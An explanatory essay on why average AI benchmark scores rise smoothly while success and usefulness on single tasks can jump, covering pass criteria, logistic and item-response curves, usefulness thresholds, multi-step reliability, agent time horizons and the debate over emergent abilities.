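# Why average AI benchmark scores rise smoothly while usefulness on single tasks can jump

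## How a benchmark score is built and when a system becomes useful

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare AI systems. Each system's marks are combined into a single score, such as 47% or 150 points on an index. These scores tend to climb fairly steadily from one generation of models to the next. But someone who needs a system for one particular purpose may find that no model can do the job for two years, and then within a few months one can. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this contrast for large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Their broad performance improves predictably as they grow, while ability at one specific task can appear abruptly.

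If the average score rises smoothly, does performance on each task also rise smoothly, and does the answer matter for predicting the impact of AI?

### From one marked answer to one number

*SWE-bench* (2023) is a programming benchmark whose tasks are real problem reports ("issues") from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A model receives a project's code and one issue, and writes a patch, which is a file specifying the lines to change. The pass criterion is that the patch applies and all the tests for that issue then pass, so a patch that fails one test out of ten gets no credit. Each issue is one task instance, and the score is the percentage of instances that the model resolves.

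Benchmarks that cover several kinds of task average their results twice. *What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on ranking language systems, describes how the marks on single instances are combined into one score per task, usually by a plain mean, and the task scores are then combined into one final score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats such a result as a measurement that estimates how a system would do on average with new examples of the same sort. A score that averages instances or combines whole benchmarks is an aggregate score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* criticizes average accuracy for revealing little about where a model fails. Two models that both score 50% may have solved none of the same instances.

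The pass criterion strongly affects how a benchmark score changes as models improve. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives formulas for two ways of scoring OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long office-style jobs on a computer. Each task gets a mark between 0 and 1. The partial score is the average mark times 100, and the binary score is the percentage of tasks with a mark of exactly 1. Suppose four tasks earn 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The partial score is 70 and the binary score is 25. If a new model completes the two nearly finished tasks, both scores become 75, so the partial score rises by 5 points and the binary score by 50. The two scores also differ widely in practice. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates a computer scored 18.5% on OSWorld 2.0 when only complete success counted and 48.4% with partial credit. The partial score is useful to a developer who wants to know how far the model gets, but the binary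 score is more useful to someone who needs the job finished.

Some aggregate scores mix both kinds of rules. Version 5.0.1 of the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). One evaluation uses a test suite to decide pass or fail. Another, on questions about long documents, requires an answer to satisfy every item on a checklist. A third, on office-software workflows, gives credit for each objective the model completes, but gives zero for the whole task if the model breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition that held at the start and must stay true. The component with the most weight in knowledge work is a rating from head-to-head comparisons, which the company rescales to run from 0 to 1.

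Under these weights, a gain of 100 rating points in those comparisons adds about three quarters of a point to the index, and so does solving five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. This makes it hard to say how much finished work one index point represents.

### The task-success curve

Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes another route to one number. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress, and its Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite index: one capability number per model, fitted to that model's results on many benchmarks. The approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It resembles item response theory, the statistics that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is

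expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a graph the formula makes an S, the logistic curve: nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle, nearly flat again close to 100%.

The same curve can describe a single task. This task-success curve plots the chance that a model passes the task against the model's capability or release date, and a steeper slope makes the change look more abrupt. Epoch AI compares two whole benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 on its scale). The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on the scale for WeirdML and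 about 13 for ARC-AGI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the same scale.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 60% chance has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. At 95% the odds are 19 and the log-odds 2.94, and at 99% they are 99 and 4.60. On a logistic curve the log-odds equal α(C − D), so each extra point of capability adds α to the log-odds, whatever the model's current capability. Going from 50% to 60% takes a log-odds gain of 0.41, while going from 95% to 99% takes a gain of 1.65, which requires about four times as much added capability.

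An aggregate score also gets harder to interpret near its ceiling. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a toy version of Epoch AI's formula. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would place a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The post includes a warning against taking its particular curves too seriously, but the uncertainty grows near the top of any S-shaped curve because the curve flattens there.

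Real success rates may not follow a logistic curve. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, fits one to pass-or-fail results against task length, measured as the time a human expert needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of curve therefore matters more at the high success rates that demanding users care about.

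A system's average success rate on a group of tasks can also differ from its rate on any one of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate is about half, but it is reliable for users whose work falls in the first third and useless for those whose work falls in the second.

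### The usefulness threshold

The usefulness threshold is the success rate or quality at which a particular user would give the system a task. It depends as much on the user and the task as on the model.

A company sells kitchen appliances abroad and needs its manuals in Portuguese, a language that nobody in the office reads. It accepts a translation only if the text needs no editing. A human translator charges €100 per text and delivers flawless work. The machine costs practically nothing, but a faulty manual that reaches customers costs the company €1,000 in reprints and returns. The company can also pay the translator €60 to check a machine text; she catches every fault, and redoes a faulty text for her usual €100. The average cost per text then depends on how often the machine gets one right:

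| Machine success rate | Human translation | Machine, unchecked | Machine, checked and redone where faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €100 | €400 | €100 |
| 85% | €100 | €150 | €75 |
| 95% | €100 | €50 | €65 |

At a 60% success rate, the machine is worthless to this client. Two texts in five are faulty, nobody in the office can tell which, and paying someone to find out would cost as much as the machine saves. At 95%, the client can send the texts out unread and still halve its costs. For part of the range between those rates, the machine and a translator work together, but above about 93%, checking the texts costs more than it is worth. A rise of a fraction of a percent past that point can therefore lead the client to stop checking altogether.

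*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the general version. In its model, a worker chooses the probability of delegating a task to AI and how much effort to spend on checking. For any given amount of checking, the worker's expected payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so it is highest at 0 or 1. The best policy is therefore to delegate always or never, and it switches when the net gain from delegating changes sign. An arbitrarily small change in the AI's reliability, or in the worker's skill at catching errors, can then move the worker from manual work to delegation, with or without checks. The model assumes the worker weighs gains and losses exactly. In practice, contracts and habit would presumably make the switch more gradual.

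Stopping the checks also changes less for the client, who makes that decision, than for the translator. At 93%, the client pays an average of €67 per text with checking and loses the same amount on average without it, so its costs do not jump. The translator's income from each text falls from €67 to nothing. Huang and colleagues find a similar difference between workers and their employers. Because the two value success and effort differently, a switch that makes almost no difference to the worker can cause a sudden gain or loss for the employer.

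The threshold for usefulness varies a good deal from user to user. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of AI adoption, Gans (2026) writes the user's payoff as 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error on the task and q is large when the stakes are low or checking is easy. Using the system is worthwhile when σ² is below q, so a person drafting a birthday speech can tolerate far more error than a person drafting a contract. In a post on the limits of its own time-horizon measure, METR (2026) puts the required success rate at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult. It adds that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task.

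The need for evidence can raise the bar further, because a system may be good enough for a cautious buyer some time before the buyer can establish that it is. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an organisation decides which of 1,676 hard questions to leave to AI, and approves a policy only if expert-checked answers give enough assurance that the error rate is below a set limit. With a limit of 5%, the organisation approved no policy in any of 30 repetitions, even after 800 expert evaluations.

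The benchmark's pass criterion may also differ from the user's. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with four people who maintain three of the projects behind SWE-bench. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, even after METR adjusted for the same maintainers accepting only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged. The models could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would, and the newest model dates from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown. Tests from real projects can also be too strict, as OpenAI pointed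 out in 2026, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change.

A task bundle is the set of tasks that make up one person's job or workflow, and most people's bundles include tasks that no benchmark scores. The translator, for example, also agrees deadlines, asks the client what an ambiguous sentence means and keeps a list of preferred terms. According to METR, an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most work involves other people and has no success measure that a program can score. A system can cross one client's threshold for manuals and leave most of the translator's bundle unchanged.

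### Jumps in scores, in use and in attention

When people say AI can "suddenly" do something, they may mean any of three events. A measured jump is a fast rise in the success rate on one task. A usefulness jump happens when the success rate passes someone's threshold and they start using AI for the task. The third event is people noticing that AI can do the task.

The size of a gain in a system's success rate doesn't determine whether the system becomes useful. Suppose an appliance company pays a translator to translate its manuals. If a single release raised an AI system's success rate on those manuals from 10% to 55%, the measured gain would be large, but the company would still need the translator. A rise from 92% to 94% would look unremarkable on a chart, yet the company would stop paying her if that rise took the system past the reliability the company needs.

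People do not always notice a system's improvement when it happens. Gans's users know a system's general reputation but cannot see how reliable it is on their own task, and he compares them to people crossing a bridge. Half the spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. If she tolerates an average of no more than 6, she is right to stay off the bridge, even though the short spans would have carried her. Better models shorten every span, but Gans argues that the improvement can be effectively invisible to users as long as they cannot tell which stretches have become safe. It also seems possible that a free trial or a newspaper story could send thousands of people to a system in the same week, after its success rates had crept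 up unnoticed for a year.

To tell whether a smooth average hides sudden changes on single tasks, we need to look at jumps in both measured performance and usefulness. Public attention matters mainly as a source of error, because a surge of new users can be mistaken for either kind of jump.

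## Theory: why an average of abrupt changes can look smooth

An average score can rise smoothly even when performance on each task changes suddenly, because the tasks change at different times. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and each has a capability level below which models always fail it and from which they always pass it. That level is 101 for one task, 102 for another, and so on up to 200. If a release raises the best model's capability from 120 to 125, the model passes five more tasks and the score goes from 20% to 25%. The next 5 points of capability add another five tasks, so the score rises in a straight line with capability, although no single task improves gradually.

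### The score as a count of flipped tasks

Let bᵢ be the capability level at which task i flips, and C the capability of the model. The model passes task i if bᵢ is no higher than C, so its score is a count:

score(C) = (number of tasks with bᵢ ≤ C) / (number of tasks)

Statisticians call this function the cumulative distribution of the levels bᵢ. Its slope at C is the density of tasks there, meaning the share of the benchmark that changes from fail to pass per unit of capability gained. A small gain in capability raises the score by the gain times that density. The model already passes tasks far below its level and still fails tasks far above it, so neither kind affects the change.

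The shape of the curve therefore depends on the threshold spread, which is how widely the levels bᵢ scatter. Evenly spaced levels give a straight line. If the levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 5, the score follows an S-shaped curve. A model at 150 that gains one unit passes about 8 more tasks in every 100, while a model at 160 passes about one more. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar sum to explain why a model's training loss can fall smoothly while the model acquires skills one at a time.

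### Tasks that improve gradually

Real tasks need not flip abruptly from failure to success. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to whole benchmarks, while item response theory fits one to each test question, giving each question its own difficulty. The Rasch model of 1960 assumes that every question's curve is equally steep, while the two-parameter model lets the steepness vary. A task that flips is the extreme case, with infinite steepness. The earliest versions used the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, according to *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a physics test. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) describes the results from the two curves as virtually indistinguishable once the parameters are on matching scales.

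*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted such curves with 192 language models as the students and 5,067 prompts from eight safety benchmarks as the questions. A "correct" answer was a safe one, such as refusing a harmful request. Within every benchmark, steepness varied about tenfold between prompts, and statistical tests rejected a common steepness. A single safety score can therefore combine prompts where models change sharply as their ability rises and prompts where they change slowly.

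The steepest estimates are somewhat doubtful, because 192 models is a small sample by the standards of the field. In a test that split the models into two halves, the 25 steepest prompts on one benchmark in the first half kept only 28% of their steepness in the second. Adding a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised that to 68%. But the prior also makes flips harder to find. If every model above some ability level passes a prompt and every model below it fails, the best-fitting steepness is infinite, and the prior will make the change look more gradual than it is in the data.

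A gentle curve doesn't prove that any one model improved gradually either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per prompt from each model, with the randomness setting at zero. Their curves show the share of models at a given ability that pass a prompt. As Hofmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, a flat curve implies that even some high-ability models failed. Each developer's models might go abruptly from failing a prompt to passing it, at a different point for each developer, and the pooled curve would still slope gently because it averages over models.

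Both versions of the theory also rank all AI models in a single order. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that, under the two-parameter model, an AI model with higher overall ability has a better chance on every question. The paper relaxes this by placing AI models and questions in a shared space, where the distance between them also affects the chance of success. Some subjects fit the single order poorly. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers a multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects, questions on high-school government separated strong models from weak ones most sharply, and those on college mathematics and abstract algebra least. A model's overall ability is therefore a comparatively poor guide to whether it will solve a user's algebra problem.

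### Three benchmarks with the same curve

Suppose every task on a benchmark has the same width w. On each attempt, the model performs at its capability C plus random luck with standard deviation w, and it passes if the total exceeds the task's threshold. If w is 0, the task flips from always failing to always passing when C crosses the threshold. The thresholds have mean M and standard deviation s.

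Pick a task at random and let the model try it once. It passes if

C + luck > M + extra difficulty

where "extra difficulty" is how far the task's threshold lies above the mean. Rearranging gives

extra difficulty − luck < C − M

If luck and extra difficulty are independent and both follow bell curves, their difference follows a bell curve too, and its variance is s² + w². The chance of passing a random task, which is the expected score, is therefore

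score(C) = Φ((C − M) / √(s² + w²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The spread of the thresholds and the width of the tasks enter only through √(s² + w²), so many different pairs of values produce the same scores. Three of them are:

| Threshold spread s | Task width w | Units for the score to climb from 10% to 90% | Units for one task to climb from 10% to 90% | Share of tasks passed twice in two attempts, when the score is 50% |
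|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 36% |
| 3 | 4 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 31% |

A model five units below the mean threshold scores 16% on all three benchmarks, a model at the mean scores 50%, and a model five units above it scores 84%. Adding more models or tasks would make the estimate of that curve more precise, but would not show which benchmark had produced it.

The same ambiguity affects published indices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* interprets a benchmark's slope α as controlling the spread in difficulty of its tasks. This is exact if the tasks flip, but otherwise α also depends on the width of each task's own curve. A logistic curve with slope α closely matches a normal curve with standard deviation 1.7/α, so ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points on Epoch AI's scale. If all its puzzles are equally steep, a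 single puzzle could climb from 10% to 90% over anything from 0 to 21 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so the puzzles might have flipped from one release to the next or improved slowly over the whole distance between those two models. Epoch AI fits the curve to average scores because many benchmarks have no finer published results, and such a fit cannot distinguish these two cases.

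The slope of an average score is the average of its tasks' slopes, so the average never rises faster than its steepest task. If the average jumps after a small gain in capability, some of the tasks must have jumped too.

### Trying the same task twice

Repeated attempts show how a model's chance of success varies across tasks, which the average score does not. Suppose a model scores 50%. If every task flips from always failed to always passed, a second attempt always repeats the first result, so the model passes half the tasks twice. If it has a 50% chance of passing each task, it passes only a quarter of them twice on average. The last column of the table gives the values in between, assuming that the two attempts at a given task are independent.

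People often estimate the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed as p^k, where p is the success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested this estimate on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many actions, and found systematic deviations from it. Averaging across tasks is one cause. If a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that it will pass four times in a row on about 6% of tasks, when it actually does so on 50%.

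Agents do seem to get consistent results when they repeat a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Narrow tasks with widely spread thresholds would produce such agreement, but runs launched together can also agree because they share a fault in the test equipment.

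### When tasks flip together

So far the score has been smooth because the tasks flip separately. If each of 1,000 tasks has a 2% chance of flipping at the next release, then on average 20 tasks flip and the score rises 2.0 points. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4 tasks, so the rise is 2.0 points, give or take 0.4.

If the same tasks instead fall into 20 groups of 50, the tasks in each group might all flip together. For example, all 50 tasks in one group might start with a scanned form that models cannot yet read. Each group has a 2% chance of flipping at each release, so the average rise is still 2.0 points, but the standard deviation is now 50 × √(20 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 31 tasks, which is 3.1 points. The score can rise only in steps of 5 points, so it never rises by exactly 2.0. It does not change at about 67% of releases, rises 5 points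 at 27%, and rises 10 points or more at the remaining 6%.

A score based on many tasks can therefore still jump, since 1,000 tasks in 20 such groups are as jumpy as 20 independent tasks. Weaker links between tasks also make the score less smooth. If any two tasks in a group have a correlation ρ, and each group has m tasks, the variance of the score's rise is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of only 0.1 in groups of 50 raises the standard deviation from 0.4 points to 1.1.

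Safety test items share causes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' abilities on two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89. Across all eight of their benchmarks, three underlying factors accounted for 77% of the variation between models, whereas a single factor accounted for 47%. These results don't show that the items change at the same release, and skills may group differently from refusals.

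Composite indices can make such groups count for more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without adding any questions. A developer who solves one kind of problem might therefore move an index further just because several benchmarks test it.

### One job with five tasks

Suppose an employer would automate an accounts clerk's work if a system could do five tasks: read an invoice, match it to an order, spot duplicates, assign the cost to an account and schedule the payment. Suppose also that these are five of the 1,000 benchmark tasks, and that the employer and the benchmark apply the same standard. If the system goes from failing all five to passing all five in one release, the employer can automate the clerk's work, but those tasks add only half a point to the score, which is about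 the size of the ordinary variation from one release to the next.

If the five tasks are independent and each has a 2% chance of flipping at a given release, the chance that all five flip at once is about three in a billion. If all five depend on one missing skill, such as reading scanned forms, the chance is 2%. A jump from doing none of the tasks to doing all of them in a single release therefore usually requires a common cause. If a model already does four of the five, only the last task has to flip, which adds a tenth of a point.

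Jobs made of several tasks also tend to become automatable later than the score suggests. If a job consists of five tasks drawn at random from a benchmark where each task flips from failure to success, the chance that a model can do all five is the score raised to the fifth power. That is 3% when the score is 50%, 33% when it is 80% and 77% when it is 95%. Tasks from the same job are probably more alike than randomly drawn ones, which would raise these figures.

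### Tasks made of many steps

A single task can also change quickly because it consists of many steps. If a task has N steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one error ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. The results for tasks of ten and a hundred steps are:

| Reliability of each step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
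| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% success per step looks modest to someone who tests single steps, but it raises the success rate on a ten-step task from about 35% to about 90%. For a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model must make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) approaches this by splitting the work into small subtasks, each handled by a separate model call, and then raising the success rate of the steps until the whole process is likely to succeed.

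Adding steps to a task delays the rise in its success rate more than it sharpens that rise. Suppose the log-odds of success on each step rise in proportion to capability. A single step then goes from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of log-odds. A ten-step task does so over 3.2 units, only about a quarter less, while its steps go from 79% to 99%. Adding more steps hardly shortens the rise further, and a hundred-step task still takes 3.1 units. But the rise starts later, because the hundred-step task stays below 10% until each step is 97.7% reliable. The rise looks abrupt partly because the steps have few percentage points left to gain by the time the task starts to work.

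### Dependent steps and recovery from errors

The formula p^N assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that depend on the same fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so the formula gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. In fact, both succeed half the time if they both need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Similarly, a task with ten steps that are each 90% reliable succeeds 35% of the time if the steps are independent. If all the errors fall on the same tenth of attempts, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if every attempt contains exactly one error, it never succeeds.

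*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula only as a baseline, partly because errors can lead to further errors. It cites an early coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder edits are more likely to fail in the first place, so the gap partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks. The paper gives more causal weight to an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong earlier outputs into its history.

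The other reason is that agents can recover from errors. Suppose an agent checks each of its ten steps, catches every error and retries once, with the same 90% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 90%. If the agent catches only half its errors, the task succeeds 57% of the time. A better checker can therefore make a task usable even if the agent gets no better at the steps themselves.

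Wang and colleagues illustrate recovery with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. These numbers are illustrative, but the model shows that an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes can matter as much as how rarely it makes them.

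The same researchers found evidence that agents fail to notice their mistakes when they examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI system annotated the runs. The sample left out successful runs, where recovery would have shown up, so the figures describe how failures unfold but don't give an overall recovery rate.

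### Task length and the same averaging problem

Tasks can also be ordered by length. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech. If the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, a small gain in capability takes a narrow band of tasks from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, which they call a crashing wave. If the success rate falls gently, the same gain raises it a little for tasks of all lengths, which they call a rising tide.

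They also show how chains of steps could produce either pattern. In their model, a task that takes a person time T has a number of critical steps proportional to T^γ, and the AI system must complete all of them without a fatal error. With γ = 1, a task four times as long has four times as many critical steps, and with γ = 0.5 it has twice as many. The number of steps the system can sustain varies, and σ measures the spread of its logarithm. If that logarithm follows a logistic distribution, the success-duration slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success per tenfold increase in task length, is −γ/σ. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer if long jobs consist mostly of loosely connected parts, which makes γ small, or if σ is large, because the system's luck varies or some long tasks are much easier than others.

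The same uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether an agent's risk of a fatal error changes during a task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the risk is constant per minute of human working time. An agent would then have a half-life, and its 50% time horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a ratio of four to six, and later analyses concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

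But the decline could come from averaging. Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, a success rate of 73% at one hour would fall to 28% at four hours and under 1% at 16. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, although its risk never changes on either kind of task. Almost all the successes on long tasks come from the kind with the 16-hour half-life.

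Zhao proves more generally that whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, a fitted curve of METR's type is compatible with a constant risk on every task, and also with a rising one. Measuring how often two runs of the same task both succeed can distinguish these cases, for the same reason that it distinguishes the three benchmarks with identical scores. Zhao's test found no evidence of a declining risk for any model in METR's data. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, it suggested a rising risk. That finding depends on several untested assumptions, including that a task's difficulty for AI does not change systematically with its length. A more direct test would run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

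## Training experiments: skills that appear suddenly in growing models

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The average loss is an aggregate score, where lower is better, and it is unusually predictable. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues reviewed evidence that it falls along a power law as developers increase computing power, data and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The deviations from the fitted line were tiny over several orders of magnitude.

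Some individual abilities had appeared abruptly over the same range. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models that write programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size. Then, between 68 and 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%.

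Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. MMLU doesn't quite fit the comparison, because it is an average over 57 subjects. If those subjects had improved at very different model sizes, the average would have risen smoothly. Many of them must have improved between 6 and 280 billion parameters, a 47-fold gap that is wide enough to make a gradual rise look like a jump.

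### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases of skills that appear suddenly as models grow in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their main examples come from five families of models, which were given a few worked examples of each task in the prompt. Models below a certain size scored no better than chance, and larger ones scored well above it.

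One of these tasks, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM had a broadly similar design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, an improvement that could not be predicted from the earlier flat results.

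BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed, came with a way to measure this sharpness. Its developers distinguished tasks with high "linearity", on which models improve gradually with size, from tasks with high "breakthroughness", on which they improve sharply at some size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reproduce the BIG-bench formula as an "emergence score":

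score = (best result − worst result) / √(median squared step between successive models)

The score is negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best one. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points. The median squared step is 100, and its square root is 10. Dividing the 85-point gap between the best and worst results by 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. If the four models had climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, the score would be 3.

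The measure has weaknesses. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, points out that a score of 8.5 falls below the cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues used for a possible emergent ability, although most readers would call a rise from 20% to 90% a jump. The score also depends on which model sizes the developer trained. Steady improvement across ten models scores 9, higher than the jump among four models did. If more than half of the steps are zero, which can happen when many small models all fail, the formula divides by zero.

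### All-or-nothing marks

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if all five digits are right. Its chance of success is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. Schaeffer and colleagues combine it with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow.

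To put numbers on their example, suppose the loss per digit is 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The chance of getting a digit right is then e^(−1/√N). If errors on different digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right is e^(−5/√N).

| Parameters | One digit right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
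| 1 billion | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 billion | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

The share of sums answered fully correctly barely rises as models grow from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, then rises rapidly, while the number of wrong digits falls from the beginning. A small test makes the contrast greater, because the 1-billion-parameter model gets 0.7% of the sums right and so has about an even chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums.

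Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Whole-answer accuracy appeared to jump with model size when the answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

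*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examined published results on BIG-bench. It used a list of claimed emergent abilities that one of the researchers behind *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had marked by hand. Over 92% of them appeared under one of two metrics. One is exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full credit only if the model's most probable option is correct. That share would be easier to interpret next to the share of all BIG-bench results that use these metrics, since the most common metrics would show the most jumps anyway. Two other tests give stronger evidence that the choice of metric can produce jumps. Google's LaMDA models jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice metric, but the jumps disappeared under a score based on the probability the models gave the correct option. The paper also deliberately produced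 jumps in image models that had shown none, for example by counting an answer as right only if the network classified several images in a row correctly.

Selection is also a problem, because some combinations of task, metric and model family would show a jump by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations.

### A user who needs every digit right

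An accounts clerk who pays invoices can't use a total with only four of its five digits right, so exact match is the correct measure for the clerk, and the number of wrong digits doesn't matter. Schaeffer and colleagues partly accept this. In their limitations, they write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study on whether human judgement itself has thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is about what a metric means for mastery of the task as well as its mathematical form.

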